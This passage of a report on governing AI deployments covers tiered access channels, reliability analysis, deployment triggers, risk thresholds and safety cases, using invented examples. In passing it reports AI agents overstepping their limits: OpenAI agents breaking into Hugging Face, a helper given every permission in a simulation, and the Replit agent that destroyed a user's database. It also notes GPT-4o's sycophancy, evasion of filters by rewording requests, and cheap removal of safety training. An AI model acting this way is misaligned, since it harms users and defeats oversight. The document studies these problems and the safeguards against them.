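LOPA works best for parts that wear out at a steady rate, but a language model's errors tend to recur whenever the same conditions do. Suppose an update makes the adviser wrong every time the river turns unusually muddy, which happens ten times a year. If operators still catch 90% of the errors, the result is 0.001 poisonings a year, ten times the target. If the wrong figures look plausible and operators miss them all, the rate is a hundred times the target. Nobody could predict this from the average of 1 error in 100,000 from before the update.

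Engineers already have this problem with ordinary software, which fails whenever conditions expose a fault rather than by wearing out. IEC 61508 therefore sets requirements for how engineers specify, build and check a system, as well as targets for random hardware failures. A language model fits those requirements poorly, since nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Testing alone is a weak substitute. By the rule of three, showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies takes about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, and the utility would have to repeat the tests after every update.

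Engineers have several replies. One is to treat the model as a likely cause of trouble and give it no credit as a safeguard. Misra and colleagues describe an older design called Simplex, which uses an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify. That controller runs the process only while a simpler, trusted component can keep the process safe or take over. The analyst then needs a pessimistic estimate of how often the model goes wrong, which is much easier to defend than a precise one.

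Another approach is to have the model write the rules rather than apply them. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn written safety regulations into checks that a computer can run, then run the checks on two processors in parallel. Engineers can inspect the checks before using them. The second processor guards against a hardware fault, but if the model mistranslates a regulation, both processors would run the same faulty check.

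The test by Taukoor and colleagues supports leaving the final check to ordinary software. They gave four small open models 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. For example, setting a machine's speed to 100 RPM is safe when its protective light beam is clear, but not when something is blocking it. Without the machine's state, no model could reliably tell the cases apart. With the rules and the state, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15, though those rules also determined the correct answers. Larger models would probably do better, but if engineers can write the rule down, they have little reason to use a language model to apply it.

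Suppliers may reply that their model makes fewer mistakes than a person. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to replace hand calculation, which also produces errors. But Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The utility chose its alarms and procedures with human mistakes in mind, so they could fail to catch some of the model's mistakes even if it makes fewer.

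Some protections don't depend on an error rate. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists several, including safety margins, designs that fail safely and barriers that stop damage from spreading. A physical limit on the dosing pump is one such protection, and it would hold even if the adviser's errors came in clusters. The pump could still deliver too little chlorine, so the utility would need a separate analysis for bacteria. Shutting off the water is a less attractive safeguard in that case, because the hospital has only 24 hours of supply.

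## Setting different safeguards for consumers, companies, governments and researchers

The invented chatbot and the water utility's adviser run on the same weights, but their developer can offer the model through several access channels, each with its own terms and safeguards, so it doesn't have to apply the same refusals to 20 million strangers and six water operators. The chatbot should probably refuse to tell someone how to break into a pump controller, while a security team the utility has hired to test its pumps may need a full answer.

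Channels fall roughly into four groups. The table mainly follows Anthropic's published rules, though government terms vary from contract to contract.

| | Consumers | Companies | Governments | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | An account; sometimes photo ID | Business registration, if they want relaxed safeguards | The agency signs a contract | Photo ID and perhaps a live selfie |
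| Refusals and filters | Full set | Full set, unless the provider has verified the team | Fewer refusals for agreed work | Relaxed for defensive security work |
| Permissions | Whatever the user connects | An administrator assigns them by role | Set by the agency, sometimes on classified networks | One person's account |
| Logging and retention | The provider keeps conversations | 30 days for the strongest models, with some exemptions | Depends on the contract; the provider may see little | The provider keeps conversations |
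| Contract terms | Standard | Negotiated; relaxed safeguards cover internal work only by default | Negotiated, with exceptions to the usage policy | Programme terms |
| Human review | Provider's staff | Provider's staff or the customer's own | Probably the agency's own staff | Provider's staff |

The rows depend on one another. A provider that keeps no conversations, for instance, has nothing for its staff to review.

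### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers its strongest public model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic first released Mythos through a restricted channel. In April 2026, it gave an early version to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Mythos's ability to write attacks justified this caution. In one test, it took 31 minutes to write an attack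 on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026).

The first public version, Fable 5, came out in June. When its filters detected a question on one of a few restricted subjects, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic found that Fable scored about as well as Mythos where the filters didn't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. A capability test of Mythos would therefore overstate what most Fable users could get in the restricted subjects, but it would be the right test of what someone could get after bypassing the filters.

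Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. If each user of the invented chatbot had one session a week, 5% would be a million sessions a week. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers immediately objected to the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions.

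Security professionals who need fewer blocks can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. In the table, a red team is a group that attacks systems with their owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-ins and writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
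| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The checks get stricter with each tier. Red Team applicants must declare that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, and must supply evidence such as testing accreditations or redacted reports. All three tiers prohibit extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. They relax only the cyber safeguards, so the biology filters still apply to a verified penetration tester who asks about dangerous biology.

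The water utility would probably get Defense Access, because running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. Defense Access suits the utility's staff, who need to find and fix weaknesses but have little reason to develop new attacks on waterworks.

### Giving people results instead of the model

A developer can also let people benefit from a capability without letting them direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can prompt the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a specific output such as a patch. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person must approve each fix, and access to the scan doesn't include access to Mythos elsewhere.

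Limiting the scanner to listing flaws works only if the customer owns the code, since a list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker. But it removes much of the risk, because nobody can use the scanner to ask for a finished attack.

The same reasoning applies to verified companies that want to serve their own customers. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the company's staff use Claude and hand over work they have reviewed, and for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet approve relaxed safeguards for products that let customers write their own prompts.

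### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI also gives vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners cyber abilities that it withholds from the public. It planned to extend GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities beyond the first testers through its Daybreak Blue channel. On 5 November 2026 it announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it describes on its *Safety* news page as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents". When a developer offers a separately named model through one channel, an assessor should ask whether its weights differ from the general model's or only its safeguards do. If the weights differ, capability tests of the general model may not apply to it.

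OpenAI made Astra's refusals stricter for ordinary accounts. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional filters back up these refusals. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wants, including long agent tasks that don't seem to involve cybersecurity.

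The effect of an interruption also depends on how the model is accessed. If OpenAI's monitor flags possible unauthorised activity by the model, a user in ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the interface that lets a company's software call the model, the task stops. That is reasonable when nobody is watching, but a false alarm could stop the invented software company's overnight agent partway through a change to the live systems. The company therefore needs a way to undo unfinished changes automatically.

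### Government versions and the Pentagon dispute

Governments get some models early to inspect them. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give federal agencies confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026).

Governments also get models built for their own work. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov for national security customers, who use it for tasks such as intelligence analysis. Claude Gov refuses less often when the material is classified. Anthropic had said in 2024 that it would make an exception to its general policy and let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its bans on weapons design, disinformation, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.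 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Fudan University describes Claude as the first frontier model authorised for the US government's classified networks.

The dispute that followed in early 2026 was about the contract's limits on use. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

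The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use and that the law and its own policies already governed both. It objected to a private supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

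In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally associated with foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it would enforce similar limits by running the model only in the cloud, with its own safeguards. Anthropic sued in March. In preliminary rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

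Anthropic and the government have since worked together on cyber defence. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to infrastructure providers in collaboration with the government, and federal officials now help review applications for Specialized Access. This cooperation isn't evidence that either side has given way on military use.

A capability threshold would not have settled the argument, because Anthropic objected to some uses of a model and not others. It was willing for the military to use the same model to analyse intelligence but not to fire a weapon unsupervised. The Pentagon's point about accountability is also serious, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. On a classified network, the supplier may also be unable to see whether the customer respects a ban. A contract can still give the supplier grounds to withdraw, but the safeguards OpenAI described run with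 the model, so if they work as intended, they don't rely on someone reporting a breach.

### Access for researchers and legal safe harbours

Safety researchers need to make a model misbehave, which the safeguards in other channels are designed to prevent. Under Anthropic's cyber programme, independent researchers can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are, while a university can apply for more as an organisation. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a separate class of access for auditors and red teams that would apply to every tier of model except the least capable.

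Anthropic has given a few outside evaluators, from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. They can presumably examine things that haven't been made public, but Anthropic chose them, and three organisations can't investigate everything that thousands of independent researchers might.

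A researcher outside these programmes risks losing their account or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections. A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension for the same work. Researchers need both, because legal protection is of little use if they lose the access they need to do the research.

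Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but it doesn't bind AI companies. It also covers only security research, so a study of whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders may fall outside it. Attackers can also claim to be researchers. A developer can make that harder by asking people to register their plans in advance, and can have an independent reviewer settle disputes so that the developer doesn't choose its own critics.

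### What the November 2026 pause left available

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The pause has no stated end date. Johnson links it to a six-week delay, but that delay seems to concern the training of Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explains that Anthropic moved the start of that training from November to January.

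Anthropic kept Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 available to everyone, and Mythos 5.2 available to verified customers. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting the model's use while it did more testing and strengthened monitoring.

Amodei's wording covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to vetted partners first, as it did with Mythos in April. That may well be the right choice if only the filters for the public aren't ready, but it means some customers may already have a "paused" model. Anyone who writes a pause into a safety framework should specify which release channels it covers.

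### Choosing a channel's safeguards

To choose safeguards for a channel, a developer needs to know who is there, what harm they could do or suffer, what legitimate work a block would prevent, and how much of the use it can see. For the invented model, the answers might look like this:

| Users | Harm they could do or suffer | Work a block prevents | What the provider sees | Sensible safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
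| 20 million chatbot users | A few seek help with weapons or fraud; many could follow bad advice | Little, if the block is narrow | Every conversation | Strict filters, and protections for under-18s |
| 40 software engineers | An outage, a data leak or a stolen key | Fixing security flaws | Requests, but not their effects on live systems | Defensive cyber access and short-lived keys |
| 6 water operators | Little misuse, but a wrong dose could reach 300,000 people | Handling a chlorine emergency | Requests, but not the pump | Few filters on water chemistry; no control of the pump |
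| 3 university researchers | Someone could steal a working jailbreak | Finding the weakness at all | Every conversation | Fewer refusals, with agreed rules on disclosure |

Stricter safeguards aren't always safer. At a water utility, a chemistry filter designed for the public might refuse an operator's question about chlorine gas during a leak.

The rule for setting limits on teenagers' use also applies here. A developer should refuse a request when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*), where *p* is now the chance that the request comes from an attacker, *H* is the harm from answering an attacker, and *B* is the harm from refusing an honest user. Suppose answering an attacker who asks for a working attack on a known flaw does 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a defender who asks for the same thing. The cut-off is then about 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 such requests to the chatbot comes from an attacker,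 it should refuse them, but verified security teams should get an answer if the figure for them is 1 in 50,000.

Suppose this estimate of harm assumes monitoring that stops nine attacks out of ten. Without monitoring, an answer to an attacker does ten times as much harm on average, and the cut-off falls to about 1 in 100,000. The developer should then refuse the verified teams too, even though they are as trustworthy as before. If a customer asks for both weaker filters and no monitoring, each request therefore makes the other more dangerous.

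### How channels fail

Verification confirms who applied for access, but someone else may be using the account. In the same example, if thieves send 1 in 10,000 of the requests from verified accounts, the chance that a request comes from an attacker rises from 0.2 to 1.2 in 10,000. That is above the original cut-off, so theft alone could make the whole channel too dangerous. Anthropic requires verified organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December its lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. The two upper tiers also limit the number of users, which makes resale harder. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit. An approved user can still pass answers to other people.

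Reviewers can also misjudge who qualifies. Some of Anthropic's security requirements rest on the applicant's own declaration, and a two-day target leaves little time to investigate a plausible front company. Wrongly refusing an applicant can also do harm, for example if the applicant is a volunteer who maintains software that thousands of hospitals use. Even a correct decision can go out of date when a company changes hands or its security team leaves.

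A product built for employees can end up serving the public. Suppose the software company gets relaxed safeguards for its security team, and another team then builds a customer help page on the same account. Strangers would then have the same access, though only the company's staff were vetted for it. Anthropic tells console customers to keep internal and public traffic in separate workspaces and doesn't allow relaxed safeguards in the default workspace. Its Team plan can't be divided this way, so customers on that plan have to rely on a rule against serving the public from that account.

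Contracts that forbid data retention can make some attacks harder to detect. Under zero data retention, a provider analyses each request and then discards it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone keeps rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it. From June 2026, Anthropic therefore kept prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had previously ruled this out. Only a small group of reviewers could read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

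Many companies have good reasons to object, including duties of confidentiality to patients or clients. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise in which the customer stores the data in its own cloud. Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. In late November, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

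Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends automated warnings to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank with a security team on duty all night may respond faster than Anthropic could, but a water utility might not open the warning until Monday. If the attacker works for the customer, the warning could go to the attacker's department. It would make sense to offer this arrangement only to customers who can show that somebody independent reads the warnings.

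These channels don't restrict anyone who has the weights. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large published model, for under $200 of computing.

### Who decides who is trusted

Tiered access lets private companies decide who may use some of the most powerful security tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but to the same company. Much of the accepted evidence, such as accreditations and annual reports, favours established firms in rich countries. A small testing firm can qualify another way, but only if it has been registered for at least a year and two of its testers hold certifications. Anthropic also sells its own security products, so it may be vetting its competitors.

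The usual defence of letting developers set access tiers is that the alternatives are worse. If everyone had the same access, developers would have to either help attackers or deny help to defenders. Developers can also act within days, and they bear some of the blame if they choose badly. This is a good argument for having tiers, but a weaker one for letting developers control every part of them.

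Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign each system to a tier according to its capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record. The system would go into the highest tier that any of these indicated. The control-room adviser would go into the top tier because a town's water depends on it. This approach takes proper account of deployment context, but an institute would need a very large staff to examine every waterworks and hospital.

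Public control also has dangers. The Pentagon dispute shows that a government can be a customer with strong views about what a supplier should allow. The Internet Governance Project worries about the growing ties between AI developers and US security agencies, and a foreign hospital might reasonably prefer that neither the developers nor the agencies review its application.

The best compromise is probably for an independent body to write the eligibility criteria, hear appeals and publish how many applicants of each kind succeed, while developers keep the power to suspend an account at once when they see an attack. Developers could start now, without waiting for a law, by publishing their refusal rates by country and size of organisation and letting someone outside the company review the cases that applicants dispute.

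## Writing triggers that respond to changes in use

A developer chooses the safeguards for an access channel with certain users and uses in mind. Later, a customer might connect the model to a pump, the audience might grow tenfold, or a busy team might stop checking the answers. A commitment made at release can't list every such change, but it can cover later risks if it states the assumptions on which somebody judged the deployment acceptable and includes triggers that require a named person to act when one no longer holds. The deployment profile already has a row for these assumptions.

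Many developers have accepted that safety triggers can take account of deployment context. In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They can define these thresholds by "deployment contexts" as well as by model capabilities, according to the wording quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

### The parts of a usable trigger

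"We will reassess the system if its use changes significantly" sounds like a commitment, but nobody could ever show that a company had broken it. A usable trigger has five parts:

| Part | Example for the invented chatbot |
|---|---|
| Something observable | Weekly users, from the account records |
| A level set in advance | Twice the number at the last assessment |
| An owner | The head of safety |
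| A deadline | 30 days |
| A required action | A new assessment, and no new accounts if it is late |

The action should include a default for when the owner does nothing, because otherwise the deployment continues unchanged during any delay. The trigger must also name who makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, the Safety Advisory Group only recommends safeguards. The company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

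The deadline should match the speed of the harm. OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But it aims for its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so most of the delay could come before anybody gives the order. A rule that the water utility's manager must switch off the adviser within an hour helps little if the manager learns of problems from a monthly report.

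The right trigger also depends on whether anyone decides to make the change. Connecting the adviser to the dosing pump takes a deliberate decision, so a trigger can require a review before the connection goes live. Operators stop reading the recommendations without ever deciding to, so a trigger for that change has to require someone to check regularly how much they still read.

### Five designs

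| Trigger | Fits best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A change in deployment conditions | Somebody plans the change, such as a new group of users | People disagree about what counts as a change |
| A level of reach | Harm grows with use | Misses changes in what people use the system for |
| A level of permission | The system acts through tools and accounts | Misses what people do on the system's behalf |
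| A level of reliance in a high-stakes setting | An error or outage could do great harm | Hard to measure |
| Leaving an approved range of conditions | Staff or software can check the conditions continuously | Little use for a product with unlimited uses |

A trigger based on deployment conditions, like the clause on significant changes in OpenAI's framework, works better if it lists the changes that count than if it relies on a word like "significant". The water utility's list might include a new water source, a new task, a new shift pattern, a new model version and any connection to other equipment. Anyone planning a change that isn't on the list could be required to ask the trigger's owner whether it counts and keep the written answer. OpenAI has made two such changes easy to recognise by requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

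Reach triggers suit the chatbot, whose expected harm grows in proportion to its use. It makes sense to review it each time its audience doubles, which keeps the number of reviews manageable. For example, growth from 2 million to 20 million people would trigger three reviews, at 4, 8 and 16 million. By the rule of three, the developer also needs twice as many clean tests after each doubling to keep the same upper bound on failures per day. The trigger should count conversations as well as people, since the same people may start using the chatbot ten times as often.

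Permission triggers are the easiest to enforce, because software can block a permission until the review is complete. They also don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule to monitor every model with tools would have applied however weak OpenAI thought the model was. OpenAI has monitored all of Astra's tool use since 7 August. In the same month, it made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, but only on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so that requirement still depends on judging capability correctly. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required, which is one reason a company might not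 want it everywhere.

Reliance is harder to measure, and Anthropic's threshold for heavily used systems includes no figure for it. The obvious measure, how often people accept the system's advice, is nearly useless for the water utility. The adviser is right 99,999 times out of 100,000, so careful and careless operators would both accept practically everything.

Planted errors distinguish a team that is still catching errors well from one that has slipped. Suppose the utility plants 50 errors in each drill, and a team fails if it misses eight or more, which triggers action. A team that catches 90% of errors in the long run would fail about 12% of drills, while a team that had slipped to 75% would fail about 95%. With four drills a year, the better team has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. That is tolerable if failing means a few days of retraining without the adviser, but not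 if it means abandoning the adviser for good.

### Approval for a stated range of conditions

The designs above mostly depend on someone predicting which changes will matter. If an approval instead covers only a specified range of conditions, anything outside that range needs a new assessment, even if nobody predicted it.

Makers of self-driving cars call such a range the operational design domain, meaning the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only within a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. According to Hawkins, in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the car drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It might do so by handing control back to a human driver.

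People who write limits for an AI deployment can easily forget to specify how a breach will be detected and what the safe state is. Under the water utility's profile, the adviser is not for use during a contamination alert, but nothing switches it off when an alert begins. The utility needs to link the alarm to the adviser so that an alert switches it off, and it needs operators who can take over.

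Hawkins warns that leaving out an important condition can lead to hazards nobody anticipated, while a very detailed description becomes unmanageable. For instance, low sun can blind a car's cameras, so a domain that covers rain and snow but not the angle of the light would be incomplete. Hawkins suggests starting with broad categories and adding detail where it turns out to affect safety. If the adviser makes more mistakes when the river is muddy, the utility should add a limit on muddiness.

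This design suits the control room much better than the chatbot. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of the international standard on these domains, notes that a car with the highest level of automation has an unlimited domain. People can ask a chatbot almost anything, so its domain is close to unlimited too. The chatbot also can't easily detect some of the most important conditions, such as whether the user is a child.

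A fixed range could leave a deployer stuck with an old model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with a similar problem in medical devices that contain AI, using predetermined change control plans. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
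2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, with pass marks set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. A significant change that isn't in the plan, or that doesn't follow the protocol, will probably need a new application. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", so the FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale. The FDA kept the same three parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

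The water utility could agree on a plan like this with its supplier. The plan might let the utility install an update to the adviser if the updated version handles 3,000 recorded cases without recommending a dangerous dose. An update that let the adviser control the pump would need a new assessment, however well it scored. This approach works less well when a developer can't specify what an update will change, which is common with general-purpose models. A supplier may know that a new version scores higher on the supplier's tests but not how it will behave in a control room.

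### Risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues suggest a principled way to set the level at which each trigger applies, starting from a risk threshold. This is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, such as a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold takes account of the deployment context.

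Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, a risk between two such limits is acceptable only if reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth.

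Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to set risk thresholds for AI. Risk thresholds apply to the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may apply to an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also let a company compare unlike risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in the same units. And a company that sets its threshold beforehand can't choose one to fit the risk estimate after seeing it.

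The main argument against risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to count, and companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Even industries with good data disagree about how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in one survey ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

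Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company would set a risk threshold, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That estimate would help it choose a capability threshold, which it can test more reliably than a risk threshold. If a direct estimate of the risk exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

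The same steps can produce a trigger for changes in use. Suppose the water utility has installed the independent shutdown system, which fails once in 1,000 times, and a separate human check that catches 90% of wrong doses. If the adviser makes *n* recommendations a day, the expected number of poisonings a year is

*n* × 365 × 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.001

This reaches the utility's limit of 0.0001 when *n* is about 274. The adviser now makes 200 recommendations a day, so the utility is within its limit, but using the adviser at a second waterworks of the same size would raise the total to 400 a day and exceed the limit.

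The result depends heavily on what the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total. If the utility's limit also had to cover poisonings from two other equally likely causes, the adviser could use only a third of it. That would allow 91 recommendations a day, which the adviser already exceeds.

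The error rate matters just as much. If the adviser is actually wrong once in 10,000 times, the original limit of 274 falls to 27. With that much uncertainty, 274 is a sensible point to require a review, but treating 273 as safe would be a mistake.

### Safety cases for one deployment

An owner who has to reopen an assessment needs to know why anyone thought the deployment was safe. A safety case records this argument. Feakins and colleagues quote a standard definition, under which it shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. A safety case for the control-room adviser might include these claims:

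| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| People catch at least 86% of wrong doses | Drills with planted errors | Eight or more misses in 50 |
| The shutdown system is independent of the adviser | Wiring, account records and tests | The adviser gets an account that opens the shutdown controller |
| Operators can manage without the adviser | Doses set by hand in drills | An operator fails the test |

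Anyone who writes the first two columns properly has done most of the work of writing the triggers in the third.

A safety case needs more than tests that find no problems. As Feakins and colleagues point out, engineers don't call an aircraft safe just because the test planes didn't crash. They also rely on decisions made throughout its design. Without the reasoning behind such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company had already decided to do. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed rules, since the argument should develop with the system. Triggers are compatible with this as long as they specify when somebody must re-examine the argument without settling the conclusion in advance.

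The water utility may have to write its own safety case with little guidance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes using a model for a single task in its definition of deployment, but it addresses companies that develop the most advanced models and excludes those that build products on them.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation even earlier, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It wants this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case eventually, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the argument harder to establish than in aviation or nuclear power. Such a case could give the utility some confidence in how OpenAI trained the model, but the utility would still have to work out how many operators it needs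 at night.

### Sample clauses for the three deployments

The following clauses are for the three invented deployments. The first combines a reach trigger with a list of new features:

> Every Monday, the head of safety will compare weekly users, daily conversations and the share of conversations about health with their levels at the last assessment. If any has doubled, the head of safety will publish a new assessment within 30 days, with at least twice as many test conversations on whatever has grown. If the assessment is late, the developer will accept no new accounts until it is finished. The developer will not release a feature that remembers past conversations or acts outside the chat until an assessment has covered it.

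If this clause had applied while the chatbot grew from 2 million to 20 million users, the developer would have reviewed it three times as its weekly conversion errors rose from 40 to 400. The clause would also have triggered a review if use had shifted towards medical questions while the audience stayed the same size. It would not have detected a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which came from a change to the model and not from new users or features. It also would not reveal harm to a small group, such as people with eating disorders, whose conversations are too few to affect any of the three measures.

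For the coding agent, the clause concerns permissions:

> The agent may use only the permissions in the inventory of 1 March. Nobody may add a permission, raise the $200 daily spending cap, remove an approval step or replace the model until the security lead has reviewed the change together with every permission the agent already has. Helper agents count as part of the agent. The security lead will decide within five working days, and if there is no decision by then, the change is refused. In an emergency, the engineer on call may grant a permission for up to four hours.

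This clause would have required a review before the agent got write access to the live systems. It would also have exposed the dangerous combination of customer records, bug reports from strangers and open internet access, because the security lead has to consider all the permissions together. A helper with every available permission, like the one Astra set up in OpenAI's simulation, would violate the clause. But the clause would not have saved Jason Lemkin's database unless someone had questioned the Replit agent's access to it during the first inventory. It also can't stop an engineer from pasting the agent's commands into their own terminal. The emergency exception is another weak point, so the company should review the clause if anyone uses the exception more than, say, twice a month.

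The control-room adviser gets a range of conditions, with a test of reliance:

> The adviser may recommend chlorine doses only while two operators are on shift, the two chlorine sensors agree to within 5%, the river's cloudiness is below 50 NTU and there is no contamination alert. If any condition fails, software will hide the recommendation within one minute and operators will set the dose by hand. The operations manager will review the deployment before it exceeds 270 recommendations a day. Every three months, the manager will run a drill with 50 planted errors and have each operator set a dose by hand. If operators miss eight or more errors, or anyone fails the manual test, the manager will switch the adviser off that day and keep it off until the team has retrained and passed. Nobody may connect the adviser to the pump or the shutdown system until the health regulator has accepted a new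 safety case.

Under this clause, cutting the night shift to one operator would switch the adviser off on the first night. If an update made the adviser unreliable in muddy water, the limit on cloudiness would prevent most of the resulting errors. If operators stopped checking, the drills would probably reveal it. But the clause wouldn't detect a new pollutant that none of the listed conditions covers. It also switches the adviser off during storms, when operators are busiest, which makes the manual test especially important.

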